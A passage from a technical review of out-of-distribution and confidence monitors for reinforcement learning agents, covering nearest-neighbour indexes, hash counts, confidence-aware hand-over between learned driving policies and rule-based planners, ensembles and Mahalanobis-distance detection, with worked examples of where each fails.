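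The effects reverse if the record contains dangerous states and the monitor raises an alarm when it finds a match, because missing a neighbour then means missing a danger. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a check of this kind for an agent that is still learning. It avoids a full search by drawing a random batch of stored unsafe states at each step and comparing their average distance from the current state with a threshold. The check can miss a very close unsafe state, either because the batch doesn't include it or because more distant states in the batch keep the average high.

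### Slow searches in unfamiliar states

Many current indexes use a graph instead of hash codes. They link each stored vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows the links towards the live vector. Developers measure such an index by its search recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours it returns. This is separate from a monitor's recall, which is the share of abnormal decisions it detects.

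Graph searches tend to be slow when the live vector is unlike the record. Jaiswal, Krishnaswamy and Garg (2022), in *OOD-DiskANN*, found that such queries took at least about ten times as long as queries resembling the record to reach the same recall on various datasets. Their main example is searching an index of images with a vector made from text, a bigger mismatch than most robots will encounter.

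Random noise is closer to what a faulty sensor produces. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) tested queries with added noise. On a standard set of image descriptors, one existing method's median search time rose from 0.37 to 444 milliseconds, far too long for a car with 50 milliseconds per image. The paper's own method became only 1.5 to 4.8 times slower on a single processor thread, and still kept the share of searches that missed their recall target within the guaranteed limit. A limit per search is more useful to a monitor than a good average, which can hide repeated failures in rare situations. However, with 100 million vectors, the new method took 56 to 71 milliseconds on one thread, and an ordinary graph index was faster for queries that resembled the record.

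Stopping a search early can save much of this time. *DARTH* (2025) predicts during a search whether the search has reached the desired recall. In tests with 100 million vectors and queries unlike them, this made the search 9.3 times faster on average than the plain graph index and still met every recall target. Some workloads remain difficult even when the search is given more time. In the *VIBE* benchmark (2025), two graph indexes never reached an average search recall of 50% on data from the attention layers of language models.

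A monitor can often stop even earlier, because it only has to check whether enough cases lie within the threshold. It can end the search as soon as it finds them in a familiar state, but it has to continue in an unfamiliar one, so the most important searches take the longest. Designers could treat a search that runs out of time as an alarm, but this would cause false alarms whenever the computer is busy.

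### An index over a robot's own experience

Few published monitors index a reinforcement learning agent's own record of experience. Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *DR-MPC*, built one for a wheeled robot that learns to drive among people. The monitor converts each state in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns, into a vector taken from inside the agent's network. It then searches these vectors with Faiss, a library for nearest-neighbour search. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) had used the same approach for images.

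The score is the distance to the 100th nearest stored state. The threshold is the average distance between successive states in the record, the same quantity García and Fernández used. Han and colleagues chose 100 neighbours so that more than 95% of states would count as familiar by the end of training. With so many neighbours, the score barely changes if the index misses a few of them. But a situation the robot has met only 50 times is likely to count as unfamiliar.

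After an alarm, a second check simulates the next two seconds, assuming that people will keep walking at their current speed. The fallback overrides the agent only if the agent's action would bring the robot too close to someone. It then picks the safe action in a fixed list that is nearest to what the path-following controller would do.

Han and colleagues compared versions with and without the monitor and its fallback in simulation, averaging over ten trials of 37,500 steps each. The monitor improved results early in training, but the final versions performed almost equally. The robot reached its goal in 58% of episodes with the monitor and 57% without it, and came too close to a person in 31% with it and 30% without it. When the researchers placed two people standing still on the path, a situation outside the training set-up, the monitor raised an alarm and the fallback steered around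 them. They give no numbers for this test.

Han and colleagues report that early in training, 21% of the actions the second check rejected would have caused a collision at the next step. By the end of training, only 5% would have. The check looks two seconds ahead, so some of the other rejected actions may have led to a collision later, but they themselves call the check overly conservative. They do not report the distance test's false alarm rate or search times.

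The physical robot's record was small enough to scan in full. The robot trained on 3.75 hours of experience at five decisions a second, or about 67,500 states. Even with 512 numbers per state, a computer could scan them all in about 7 milliseconds. The experiment therefore shows that an index can run on a working robot, but gives little evidence of how it would perform on millions of states.

A monitor that predicts future states needs many more searches. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes one that predicts 200 possible futures of ten steps each and measures the distance from each predicted state to the nearest entry in a record of human demonstrations, which takes 2,000 searches per decision.

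### Counting codes instead of storing cases

Reinforcement learning researchers first used hash codes to encourage exploration. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, counted how often an agent had visited each code and added a bonus to the reward:

$$r^{+}(s)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(\phi(s))}}$$

where φ(*s*) is the code of state *s*, *n* is its count and β sets the size of the bonus. A state with a rare code earned the agent more, so it learned to seek out new situations. In the Atari game *Freeway*, the average score rose from 16.5 to 31.6 with codes made directly from the pixels. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the same codes left it at 0, while codes made from a coarse summary of the screen raised it to 238. *VDSC* (2024) still uses such counts to help decide when an agent should explore.

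A monitor could use the same table to raise an alarm when the live state's code has a count of zero. It would need very little memory, but without stored vectors it could not check the live state's true distance from recorded states, so its accuracy would depend heavily on code length. Tang and colleagues used 32 bits for simulated control tasks and 256 for pixel inputs. Two states only 1° apart share a 32-bit code 84% of the time, but a 256-bit code only 24% of the time. A long code would therefore cause many false alarms, but shortening it would give the same code to states that differ in important ways.

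Very similar images can also get different codes. Yin, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Hashing over Predicted Future Frames for Informed Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared real game screens with predictions of the same screens. In every game, the codes for a pair could differ even when the two images looked almost identical, until the researchers retrained the network that produced the features to give similar features for both images.

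To save computing time, Tang and colleagues also tried a counting Bloom filter, which stores the counts in six fixed arrays of about a million positions each. Each code points to one position in every array. Adding a state increases the counters at its code's positions, and the lowest of them serves as the state's count. A stored code is never mistaken for a new one, but a new code can appear stored if other codes have already used all its positions. With 100,000 different codes in the filter, this would happen to fewer than one new code in a million. With a million codes, it would happen to about 6%, and a monitor would miss those states.

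### Condensing the record

Keeping only a few representative cases also saves time. Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle ahead from camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning applies the brakes. The record contains 4,488 images taken in daylight, with little or no rain and only cars as obstacles.

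The program picks an image at random as a representative and removes all images within a distance *d* of it. It repeats this until no images are left, then tries random swaps to bring the representatives closer to the images they represent. At run time, the monitor estimates how common images like the current one were in the record from the nearest representatives, giving more weight to those that represent many images. It flags an image when this estimate is too low and raises an alarm after several flags within a short window.

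| | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives | 145 | 36 |
| Time per image | 20–21 ms | about 6 ms |
| False alarms in normal runs | 0 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Missed runs with heavy rain | 2 of 74 | 0 or 1 of 74 |
| Missed runs with a bicycle ahead | 0 of 27 | 2 of 27 |

Each comparison takes 0.14 milliseconds, so searching all 4,488 images would take more than half a second, during which the car would receive 12 new images. Searching either condensed record fits within the 50 milliseconds available.

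The smaller record did slightly worse on normal runs and bicycles and slightly better on heavy rain. The bicycle misses are the most serious, since the braking system crashed into the bicycle in all 27 runs. However, Yang and colleagues also lowered the flagging threshold for the smaller record, from 0.92 to 0.78, so the difference may not come from the missing images. In a separate test with misleading lines painted on the road, the monitor warned before all 69 crashes, whether its record held 243 representatives or 114.

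Condensing affects rare situations most. The first step leaves every image within *d* of a representative, but the swaps reduce the total distance over all images, so they can remove a rare image's representative to fit common images better. Even if the representative remains, it has little weight. Suppose it stands for 3 images and the other representatives used in the estimate stand for 997. Unless other representatives are also close, a live image identical to the rare one then gets only 0.3% of the estimate it would get if its representative had all the weight. The monitor will probably flag it, even though the record contained that situation. Equal weights would avoid this, but a single corrupted image could then count as much as a thousand good ones.

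Dropping rare cases can be more dangerous if the record includes how episodes ended, because the rare cases usually include failures. Designers could condense the successful episodes and keep every failure.

Yang and colleagues also describe a way to skip comparisons without losing accuracy. They calculate the distances between all representatives in advance. If the live image is 0.1 from representative P, and Q is 0.6 from P, then Q must be at least 0.5 from the live image. If the monitor only needs representatives within 0.3 of the live image, it can skip Q. This works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but it saves few comparisons when all the distances are similar, for the same reason that trees fail.

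### Recorded test runs

Records of normal operation contain few failures, but test runs can supply many. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, a tool for testing agents before deployment. Delta searches for starting states from which the agent fails and records everything the agent does during the search. Two hours of testing found about 77 failures in a cart agent that succeeded in 97 of 100 ordinary episodes.

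Delta then uses the recorded runs to train a second agent, the challenger, without further interaction with the environment. Both agents start from the same state, and if the challenger earns a higher total reward, Delta reports that the original agent could have done better. He and colleagues call the method self-referential differential testing because the standard for judging the agent comes from its own history.

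Hashing helps Delta choose which starting states to vary next. It gives every state in both runs a code from random hyperplanes and calculates

$$I=\frac{|H_{\text{agent}}\cap H_{\text{challenger}}|}{|H_{\text{agent}}|}$$

where each *H* is the set of codes that occur in one run. If the agent's run has 40 different codes and the challenger's run contains 10 of them, the overlap is 0.25. Delta gives priority to starting states with a low overlap, because the two agents behave differently there.

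In the cart task, Delta found an average of 106 cases in which the challenger did better, compared with 68 without the overlap measure. Removing the measure also lowered the number in the other four tasks. He and colleagues did not compare hashing with an exact measure of overlap, so the results support using overlap but don't show how much the codes distort it. They describe their hashing as based on ordinary distance, but the hyperplanes in their procedure pass through the origin, so the codes reflect only direction, and a small wobble of the pole would count as fully overlapping with a large one in the same proportions.

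Further training on the challenger's better runs removed all the known cart failures, and a new two-hour search found no others. For a simulated one-legged robot, the same kind of search still found 106 failures, down from 154.

Test logs like these could give a monitor the failures that its record lacks, but the designers would have to label each episode with its outcome. Otherwise, the states that led to the 77 falls would count as familiar. The logs are also a poor basis for setting a false alarm rate, because the tool picks starting states that are rare in ordinary operation.

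## Driving policies that hand over when records are few

A monitor can also use the rewards in its record to estimate how well an agent will probably do in its current situation. Zhong Cao, Diange Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing built several self-driving systems on this idea. Each system combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a planner that follows hand-written rules. The learned policy drives only when there is enough evidence that it will do better than the planner. Otherwise the planner takes over, both in unfamiliar states and in familiar ones where the learned policy has often failed. A likeness monitor would not flag those familiar states.

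### Confidence from recorded outcomes

In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learned policy intervene only when the planner appears to have difficulty with the situation and confidence in the learned policy is high. They wanted to benefit from a policy that had not finished training. In simulated driving on a two-lane roundabout, their system, CARL, did better than either the planner or the learned policy alone.

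CARL derives its confidence from the data recorded in training, using the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, the standard form of the central limit theorem. If *n* independent results each have standard deviation σ, their average varies around its true value roughly like a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√*n*. Quadrupling the number of records therefore halves the uncertainty. According to *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, CARL calculates the distribution of the true action values in this way, and confidence is low when the learned policy's value is below the planner's.

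A textbook version of such a rule, which may differ in detail from CARL's, uses a lower bound on the difference between the two controllers:

$$B=\bar G_L-\bar G_P-1.645\sqrt{\frac{s_L^2}{n_L}+\frac{s_P^2}{n_P}}$$

Here $\bar G_L$ is the average return over the $n_L$ similar cases where the learned policy acted, and $s_L$ is the standard deviation of those returns. The symbols with *P* are the corresponding values for the planner. The factor 1.645 makes this a 95% bound. The learned policy drives if *B* is above zero.

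Suppose a successful run counts as 1 and a failed run as 0.

| Learned policy | Planner | Difference | Lower bound *B* | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 successes in 10 runs | 7 in 10 | 0.20 | −0.08 | Planner |
| 90 in 100 | 70 in 100 | 0.20 | +0.11 | Learned policy |
| 3 in 3 | 7 in 10 | 0.30 | +0.06 | Learned policy |

The first two rows show the intended behaviour. Their success rates are the same, but only the larger record is strong enough evidence. About 21 runs of each controller would be enough.

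The third row shows how the formula can fail. Three identical results have a standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives no uncertainty for the learned policy's success rate. Yet a policy no better than the planner would succeed three times in a row 34% of the time. The theorem applies to large samples, so a rule based on it also needs a minimum number of records.

The rule needs many more runs as both controllers improve. It needs about 264 runs of each controller to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 97% one. Such records accumulate slowly on real roads. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres between disengagements (moments when a human driver takes over) for automated cars in the United States. At that rate, cars would drive about a million kilometres to record 21 disengagements, and few of those would involve the same situation.

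A rule that requires records before the learned policy can act can also keep the policy out of a situation indefinitely, because the policy has to try an action to produce records of it. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) raises insufficient exploration as a problem with safety constraints in general.

### DCARL and the promise of continuous improvement

CARL's successor, dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning (DCARL), is for a policy that keeps learning from data collected while driving. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) begin by observing that more training data can make a driving policy worse. They claim that with DCARL, further training always improves or maintains performance, and that the car "matches or outperforms the default self-driving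 policy at any stage". They base the first claim on what they call the worst confidence value.

The researchers tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it on the vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympic Games. The road tests show that the system can run on a real car, but they are weaker evidence for "always", because a handful of demonstrations can't establish how often a rare hand-over fails.

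### Ten networks and a counter

*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a related system, uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL). It is meant to detect two causes of bad decisions: too little training data, and a network that has fitted its data poorly.

For the first cause they use the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one. For the ten runs with nine successes, a program draws ten runs at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, and calculates the success rate. It repeats this many times. About 35% of the new samples miss the single failure and give a rate of 100%, while others give 80% or less. This spread shows how uncertain the original 90% is.

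For the second cause, they train an ensemble, a set of networks with the same structure but different random starting weights. The networks' outputs differ widely at first and move closer together during training. If the outputs still differ in some state, the networks have not converged on a value there.

UBRL combines both methods in ten networks that estimate the action value *Q*. Each record carries ten random bits, which determine the networks that may learn from it. A network receives any given record with a probability of 80%. At each decision, UBRL then does the following:

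1. It compares every available action with the planner's action. A network votes for an action if it gives that action a higher value than the planner's. The action with the most votes becomes the learned policy's choice.
2. It checks that the average value of this action over the ten networks is at least that of the planner's action.
3. It checks that the share of votes is above a threshold:

$$P_o(s)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\left[Q_n(s,a_L)>Q_n(s,a_P)\right]$$

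4. It checks that the networks have trained often enough on both actions in similar states.

If any check fails, UBRL uses the planner's action. For the last check, it divides the range of every state variable into ten equal intervals and treats states in the same cell of the resulting grid as similar. It uses a tree index to look up the count for the current cell.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues note that this count is the number of times the networks trained on a case, which can far exceed the number of records. UBRL stores its records and trains on them repeatedly in batches of 64. If the program trains on one batch per driving step, as the published procedure suggests, it uses each record about 64 times on average. A count of 431 would then correspond to about seven records. UBRL also reuses dangerous cases more often than others, so a single near-crash could reach a high count.

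The 80% sharing has a weakness too. Suppose each network learned exactly the average of its own records. If every network receives a record with probability *p*, their averages spread by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

With *p* = 0.5 this equals the correct σ/√*n*, but with *p* = 0.8 it is only half as large. If the learned policy succeeded in nine of ten runs and the other policy in seven of ten, about 99% of networks would then vote for the learned policy, instead of 88%. Different starting weights make the networks disagree more, but not necessarily by the right amount.

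The vote also favours actions that do well by chance. If untrained networks voted at random, a given action would win at least six of ten votes 38% of the time. UBRL picks the best of up to seven alternatives to the planner's action, so the chosen action would reach six votes more often. The training count guards against this early on, when most cells are empty.

### A left turn in simulation

Zhou, Cao and colleagues tested UBRL in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had to turn left at a T-junction without traffic lights, among vehicles whose behaviour varied randomly. An attempt failed if the car collided or stood still for about five seconds.

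The planner generates seven possible trajectories, predicts where the other vehicles will go, and discards any trajectory that would lead to a collision. It picks the best of the rest, or brakes if none remain. The learned policy chooses among the same trajectories and a braking option, but its choice doesn't have to pass the collision check, so it can use gaps that the planner's simple predictions rule out.

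The researchers saved the policy at many stages of training and made 1,000 attempts with each version. The learned policy alone did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps and levelled off after about 200,000. UBRL did better than the planner at every stage they tested, and its success rate rose from 67.2% at the start to 94.8%.

The initial failure rate is probably close to the planner's, since an untrained policy would seldom have passed the checks. A fallback that fails in nearly a third of attempts is a low standard, and the final system still failed in about 5%.

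Three example cases show how the two measures relate to the amount of training.

| Case | Times trained | Variance between the ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 431 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 38 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.017 |

Disagreement rises as training data become scarcer, but the variance with no training is only about 3.4 times the variance with 431 passes. The networks' values for the third case were still close to the true value. A hand-over there would correctly indicate missing data, but the policy might have driven well.

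In a fourth case the hand-over appears to have helped. The learned policy began to cross the junction with a variance of 0.007. After 0.2 seconds, its next action would have accelerated the car past 5 metres per second into a state with no training data, where the variance was 0.028. The planner took over, braked almost to a standstill and let another vehicle pass. The learned policy resumed after 0.6 seconds and completed the turn. Zhou, Cao and colleagues say that the car might have collided without the hand-over.

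Tests with different thresholds give indirect evidence about needless hand-overs. At the end of training, raising the required share of votes above 40% reduced the success rate, so the stricter vote must have blocked actions that were, on balance, better than the planner's. Removing the training count also lowered performance, which suggests that the vote alone had let some bad decisions through. But requiring more than about 80 training passes made UBRL too cautious. Zhou, Cao and colleagues do not report false alarm or missed-case rates.

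### An ensemble for a motorway lorry

Three years earlier, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used disagreement without a count or a comparison with a planner. Their agent drives a 16-metre lorry on a simulated one-way motorway with three lanes. It also has ten networks, and each has a 50% chance of receiving any given record.

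To each trainable network *f* they add a second network *p* with fixed random weights, called a randomised prior:

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+\beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

Where there are records, training adjusts *f* to cancel the random part, so the ten totals agree. Elsewhere, *f* need not cancel it, so the totals tend to differ. The factor β, which the researchers set to 50, determines how large these differences can be.

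Each action's score is its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its ten values divided by their average. In ordinary test episodes, the scores of the chosen actions settled at about 0.01 after four million training steps, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. The agent takes the action with the highest average value among those scoring below the threshold. If there is none, the lorry stays in its lane and brakes hard, at 4 metres per second squared.

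They then put the trained agent into situations that it had never met:

- **Oncoming vehicles:** the score rose above 0.2, ten times the threshold.
- **A stopped car 300 metres ahead, with slower traffic blocking the next lane:** an ordinary agent with a single network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also gave the highest value to keeping its speed. But the score passed the threshold once the car came within the sensor range of 200 metres, and the lorry braked in time.
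- **A car approaching from behind at 55 metres per second in the next lane:** the ordinary agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble scored the lane change above 0.025 but gentle braking at only about 0.015. It therefore braked gently and changed lanes after the car had passed.

The stopped car shows why the timing of a hand-over matters. At 25 metres per second, the lorry needs about 78 metres to stop with hard braking, so an alarm at 200 metres left almost five seconds before hard braking had to begin. With the agent's gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared, the lorry would have needed 313 metres, which is more than the sensors cover. In the third situation, the score was only a quarter above the threshold.

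These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method misses an unfamiliar situation. Hoel and colleagues also switched the threshold off in the ordinary test episodes, which leaves the effect of false alarms on normal driving unknown.

The coefficient of variation has its own drawback, which is that it depends on the zero point of the reward. Suppose an action is worth about 100 and the networks differ by 1, so the score is 0.01. If the designers subtract 0.9 from every reward, then with this agent's discount factor of 0.99 the value of a long run falls by 90. The same disagreement now gives a score of 0.1 and triggers an alarm, although the task hasn't changed. UBRL's vote avoids this problem because it only compares two actions.

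### Counting records or measuring disagreement

The two measures fail in different places.

| | Counting similar cases | Disagreement between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | The cell is full but the network has learned the wrong value | All the networks make the same mistake |
| False alarms | The cell is empty but the network generalises well | The networks differ but the policy's choice is still good |
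| Memory | Counts for every visited cell | Ten sets of weights |
| Work per decision | One search | Ten network evaluations |
| Extra training | None | Ten networks instead of one |

Counting records becomes harder as the state includes more numbers. If a state describes four vehicles with four numbers each, dividing each number's range into ten intervals produces 10¹⁶ cells. UBRL collected a little over 300,000 frames (single time steps), so nearly all the cells would be empty. Wider intervals would leave a smaller share of cells empty, but would also put a safe gap and a dangerous one in the same cell.

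An ensemble can generalise between cells. Its main drawback is training time. Hoel and colleagues trained their ten networks in parallel but still needed 72 hours for five million steps, compared with 36 for a single network. They cite another implementation in which training time rose by only 20%.

Neither the number of records nor the disagreement between networks captures the randomness of traffic itself. If other drivers unpredictably cut across and cause a failure in one run out of ten, a large record will lead all ten networks to agree on a 90% success rate, even though any given run may still fail. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) therefore estimates this randomness as well as the uncertainty caused by missing knowledge.

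### What the guarantee assumes

UBRL's stated aim is for the combined system to do at least as well as the planner in every state. The networks learn the value of taking an action once and then following the planner. If these values were correct, and the car departed from the planner only when doing so was at least as good, then by a standard result in reinforcement learning, even repeated departures could not make the car do worse than the planner.

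The result depends on accurate values, but a majority vote does not limit the errors in them. Even small errors add up. A five-second turn at ten decisions a second involves 50 decisions, so if the networks overrate the learned action by 0.01 each time, the total loss can reach 0.5 on a scale where a successful turn is worth 1.

The records must also be independent of each other. Fifty consecutive frames from one turn share the same outcome, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. If the program counts each frame as a separate run, the lower bound tightens too quickly.

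The reward must also reflect what the operator cares about. UBRL's reward is 1 for completing the turn and 0 for colliding or getting stuck. Suppose the planner gets stuck in 30% of attempts and crashes in 3%, while the learned policy gets stuck in 5% and crashes in 8%. The learned policy succeeds 87% of the time against the planner's 67%, so the rule selects it even though it crashes more than twice as often.

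Above all, the recorded outcomes must still match current road conditions. Zhou, Cao and colleagues trained and tested UBRL in the same kind of traffic at the same junction, so their results don't show how it performs when conditions change. The earlier example with 100 runs of each controller can show what would happen in that case.

Suppose all the records come from dry roads and the road is now wet. UBRL's state contains positions, speeds and headings but not grip, so the dry-road records still match. On the wet road, the learned policy's success rate falls from 90% to 50% because it relies on quick acceleration, and the planner's falls from 70% to 65%. The lower bound is still +0.11, so the learned policy continues to drive.

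Adding new outcomes to the record corrects this only slowly. If half of the wet runs fail, the lower bound drops below zero after 36 runs, 18 of them failures. With 1,000 dry runs of each controller on record, the same drop takes about 740 wet runs, 370 of them failures. The planner would have failed in about 260 of those runs. A larger record makes the rule more reliable while conditions stay the same, but delays the hand-over after a change. The planner's recorded success rate also stays at the outdated 70% during this time, because the planner is not driving.

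Designers could give recent outcomes more weight. That shortens the delay but leaves fewer effective records, which causes more needless hand-overs. Checking directly whether the car still responds as it did in training could raise an alarm before many runs have failed.

### Later work

*Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) extends the idea to situations with few or no records. Its planner simulates what will happen next with a model trained on real driving data, and calculates confidence in a driving policy from confidence in the model's predictions. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a lower bound to control learning, replacing the current policy only if the lower bound on the new policy's performance exceeds the current policy's performance.

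Other researchers continued to work on switching between controllers in 2025. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) treats a measure of confidence in the learned decisions as essential for safety at junctions without traffic lights. The training method in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence and is meant to require less human intervention. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still cites DCARL.

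The Tsinghua group turned to explaining hand-overs after they happen. DRARL, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, starts from a disengagement and searches for its cause. A network trained on the agent's stored experience predicts where each nearby vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian could go next. If the actual position is very improbable under these predictions, DRARL marks the state as OOD. It traces each road user's movements back from the disengagement and takes the first OOD state as the start of the cause.

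DRARL then builds simulated variations of the event and retrains the policy on them. The researchers analysed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in CARLA. In one group of 100 cases, a cyclist or pedestrian rushes across the road.

If DRARL finds no OOD state, it classifies the disengagement as "casual", meaning that the driver intervened although the policy was not at fault, and leaves the policy unchanged. DRARL would therefore discard the driver's correction if the policy made its mistake in a familiar situation.

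## Comparing a state with training features inside the policy network

A grid like UBRL's cannot describe a camera image or a game screen, which consists of thousands of numbers. Comparing raw pixels also works poorly, because shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel changes many values but not the situation, while a small obstacle ahead changes only a few values. The policy network turns each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. In *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measure how far the features of a live state are from those of training states. They first posted the method in 2021 as *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and later named it MDX. Researchers had used the same approach for image classifiers since 2018.

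### The feature vector

The early layers of a game-playing network respond to patterns on the screen, later layers combine these patterns, and the last layer produces one number per action. MDX takes its features from the second-to-last layer, which outputs 512 numbers. The last layer has no other input, so two screens with identical features lead to the same action probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the training features vary most. A covariance matrix has 131,328 different entries for 512 features and 1,275 for 50, so estimating the smaller matrix takes far fewer states. However, the monitor may miss an abnormal state that differs from the training states mainly in a direction that was dropped because it hardly varied during training.

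*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) examined which feature directions to keep for image classifiers. Keeping only the most useful ones raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required abnormal images, and the best directions for one kind of abnormal image made other kinds harder to detect.

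### One group per action

MDX groups the training states by the action the policy chose and calculates the mean and covariance of their features for each action. Training tends to separate the features of states that call for different actions, because the last layer has to distinguish them.

Grouping the cases by action solves a problem from the five-case cart record. The average of all five cases lay in an empty gap, where the Mahalanobis score was zero. Cases A, B and C form the "right" group and D and E form the "left" group, and neither group's centre is in the gap.

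The states grouped under one action may still form several separate clusters. A game agent might move left to dodge one object and to catch another, and the average of those states could resemble neither. Rare actions can also leave a group with too few states. With 50 features and 50 or fewer states, the group's covariance matrix has no inverse, so the designers must add a small constant to its diagonal, merge groups or collect more data.

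For a state *s* with features *f(s)*, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group:

$$M(s)=\min_a\,(f(s)-\mu_a)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_a^{-1}\,(f(s)-\mu_a)$$

where $\mu_a$ is the average of the features for action *a* and $\Sigma_a$ is their covariance matrix.

### Two states at the same ordinary distance

Suppose there are only two features, and the "left" group has

$$\mu=\begin{pmatrix}5\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

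The 0.8 means the two features usually rise and fall together. State P has features (6, 4), so both are 1 above average. State Q has features (6, 2), so the first is 1 above average and the second is 1 below.

| State | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| P | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (1 + 1 − 1.6) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 1.1 |
| Q | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (1 + 1 + 1.6) ÷ 0.36 = 10 |

Each of Q's features has an ordinary value, but the combination is rare. If the features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 57% of the group's states score higher than P, and only 0.7% score higher than Q.

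### The threshold and its assumption

Under the same bell-curve assumption, the squared distance from a state to its own group follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve whose shape depends only on the number of features. Designers can therefore choose a false alarm rate and look up the threshold. For a 1% rate, the threshold is 9.2 with two features, which P passes and Q does not, and 76.2 with 50 features.

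The statistical argument in the 2021 version covers the distance to one group, but the score uses the distance to the nearest of several. Considering more groups can only lower an ordinary state's score, so the false alarm rate should stay at or below 1%. However, with more groups, an abnormal state is also more likely to be close to one of them by chance.

With 50 features, the threshold is very sensitive to the estimated spread. If ordinary features in deployment have a standard deviation 10% larger than in the record, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If it is 20% larger, about 36% of ordinary decisions trigger an alarm.

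Network features often don't follow a bell curve. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 image models and found that the feature vectors varied widely in length, which they consider a severe violation of the bell-curve assumption. Dividing each vector by its length consistently improved detection. This could make detection worse for an agent whose state is a few physical measurements, because a violent swing of the pole could then match a gentle one, as it can with hash codes.

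The 2024 version of MDX adds a threshold based on conformal inference, which does not assume a bell curve. In its basic form, this method ranks the scores of normal states that the designers set aside. With 999 such scores and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The false alarm rate is then at most 1% on average, provided that the live and reserved normal states come from the same distribution and are interchangeable. Consecutive frames of one game are not interchangeable because they are nearly identical, so 999 frames from a single episode would be a poor basis for a threshold.

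### When the record contains corrupted states

A faulty sensor or earlier tampering may have left abnormal states in the record. These shift the average and inflate the covariance, so that similar states later look ordinary.

For example, a single feature might have recorded values of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 9.0, where the last is an error. The average of all six is 5.67 and the variance is 2.24. The squared distance of the erroneous value is 3.33² ÷ 2.24 ≈ 5.0, which is below the 1% threshold of 6.6 for one feature, so the monitor would accept it.

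The robust version of MDX uses the minimum covariance determinant. This method searches for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means the most tightly packed subset, and calculates the average and covariance from that subset alone. In the example, the tightest five values have an average of 5.0 and a variance of 0.02, which gives the value 9.0 a score of 800. Programs usually enlarge the covariance afterwards because the tightest subset understates the spread of normal data, but no reasonable correction would bring the score below the threshold.

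The robust calculation cannot distinguish an error from a rare but legitimate situation. If 3% of the states come from a bonus level that the agent rarely reaches, those states may fall outside the chosen subset. The monitor would then raise alarms on that level even though the agent had trained there.

### Tests on Atari games

The 2021 experiments used six Atari games and agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of abnormal state, which Müller and colleagues describe in their review of the field:

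- **Random:** the researchers added noise from a bell curve to the observations.
- **Adversarial:** they used the network's own weights to calculate small changes to the screen that would disturb its output.
- **Out-of-distribution:** they replaced some of the screens in a run with screens from a different game.

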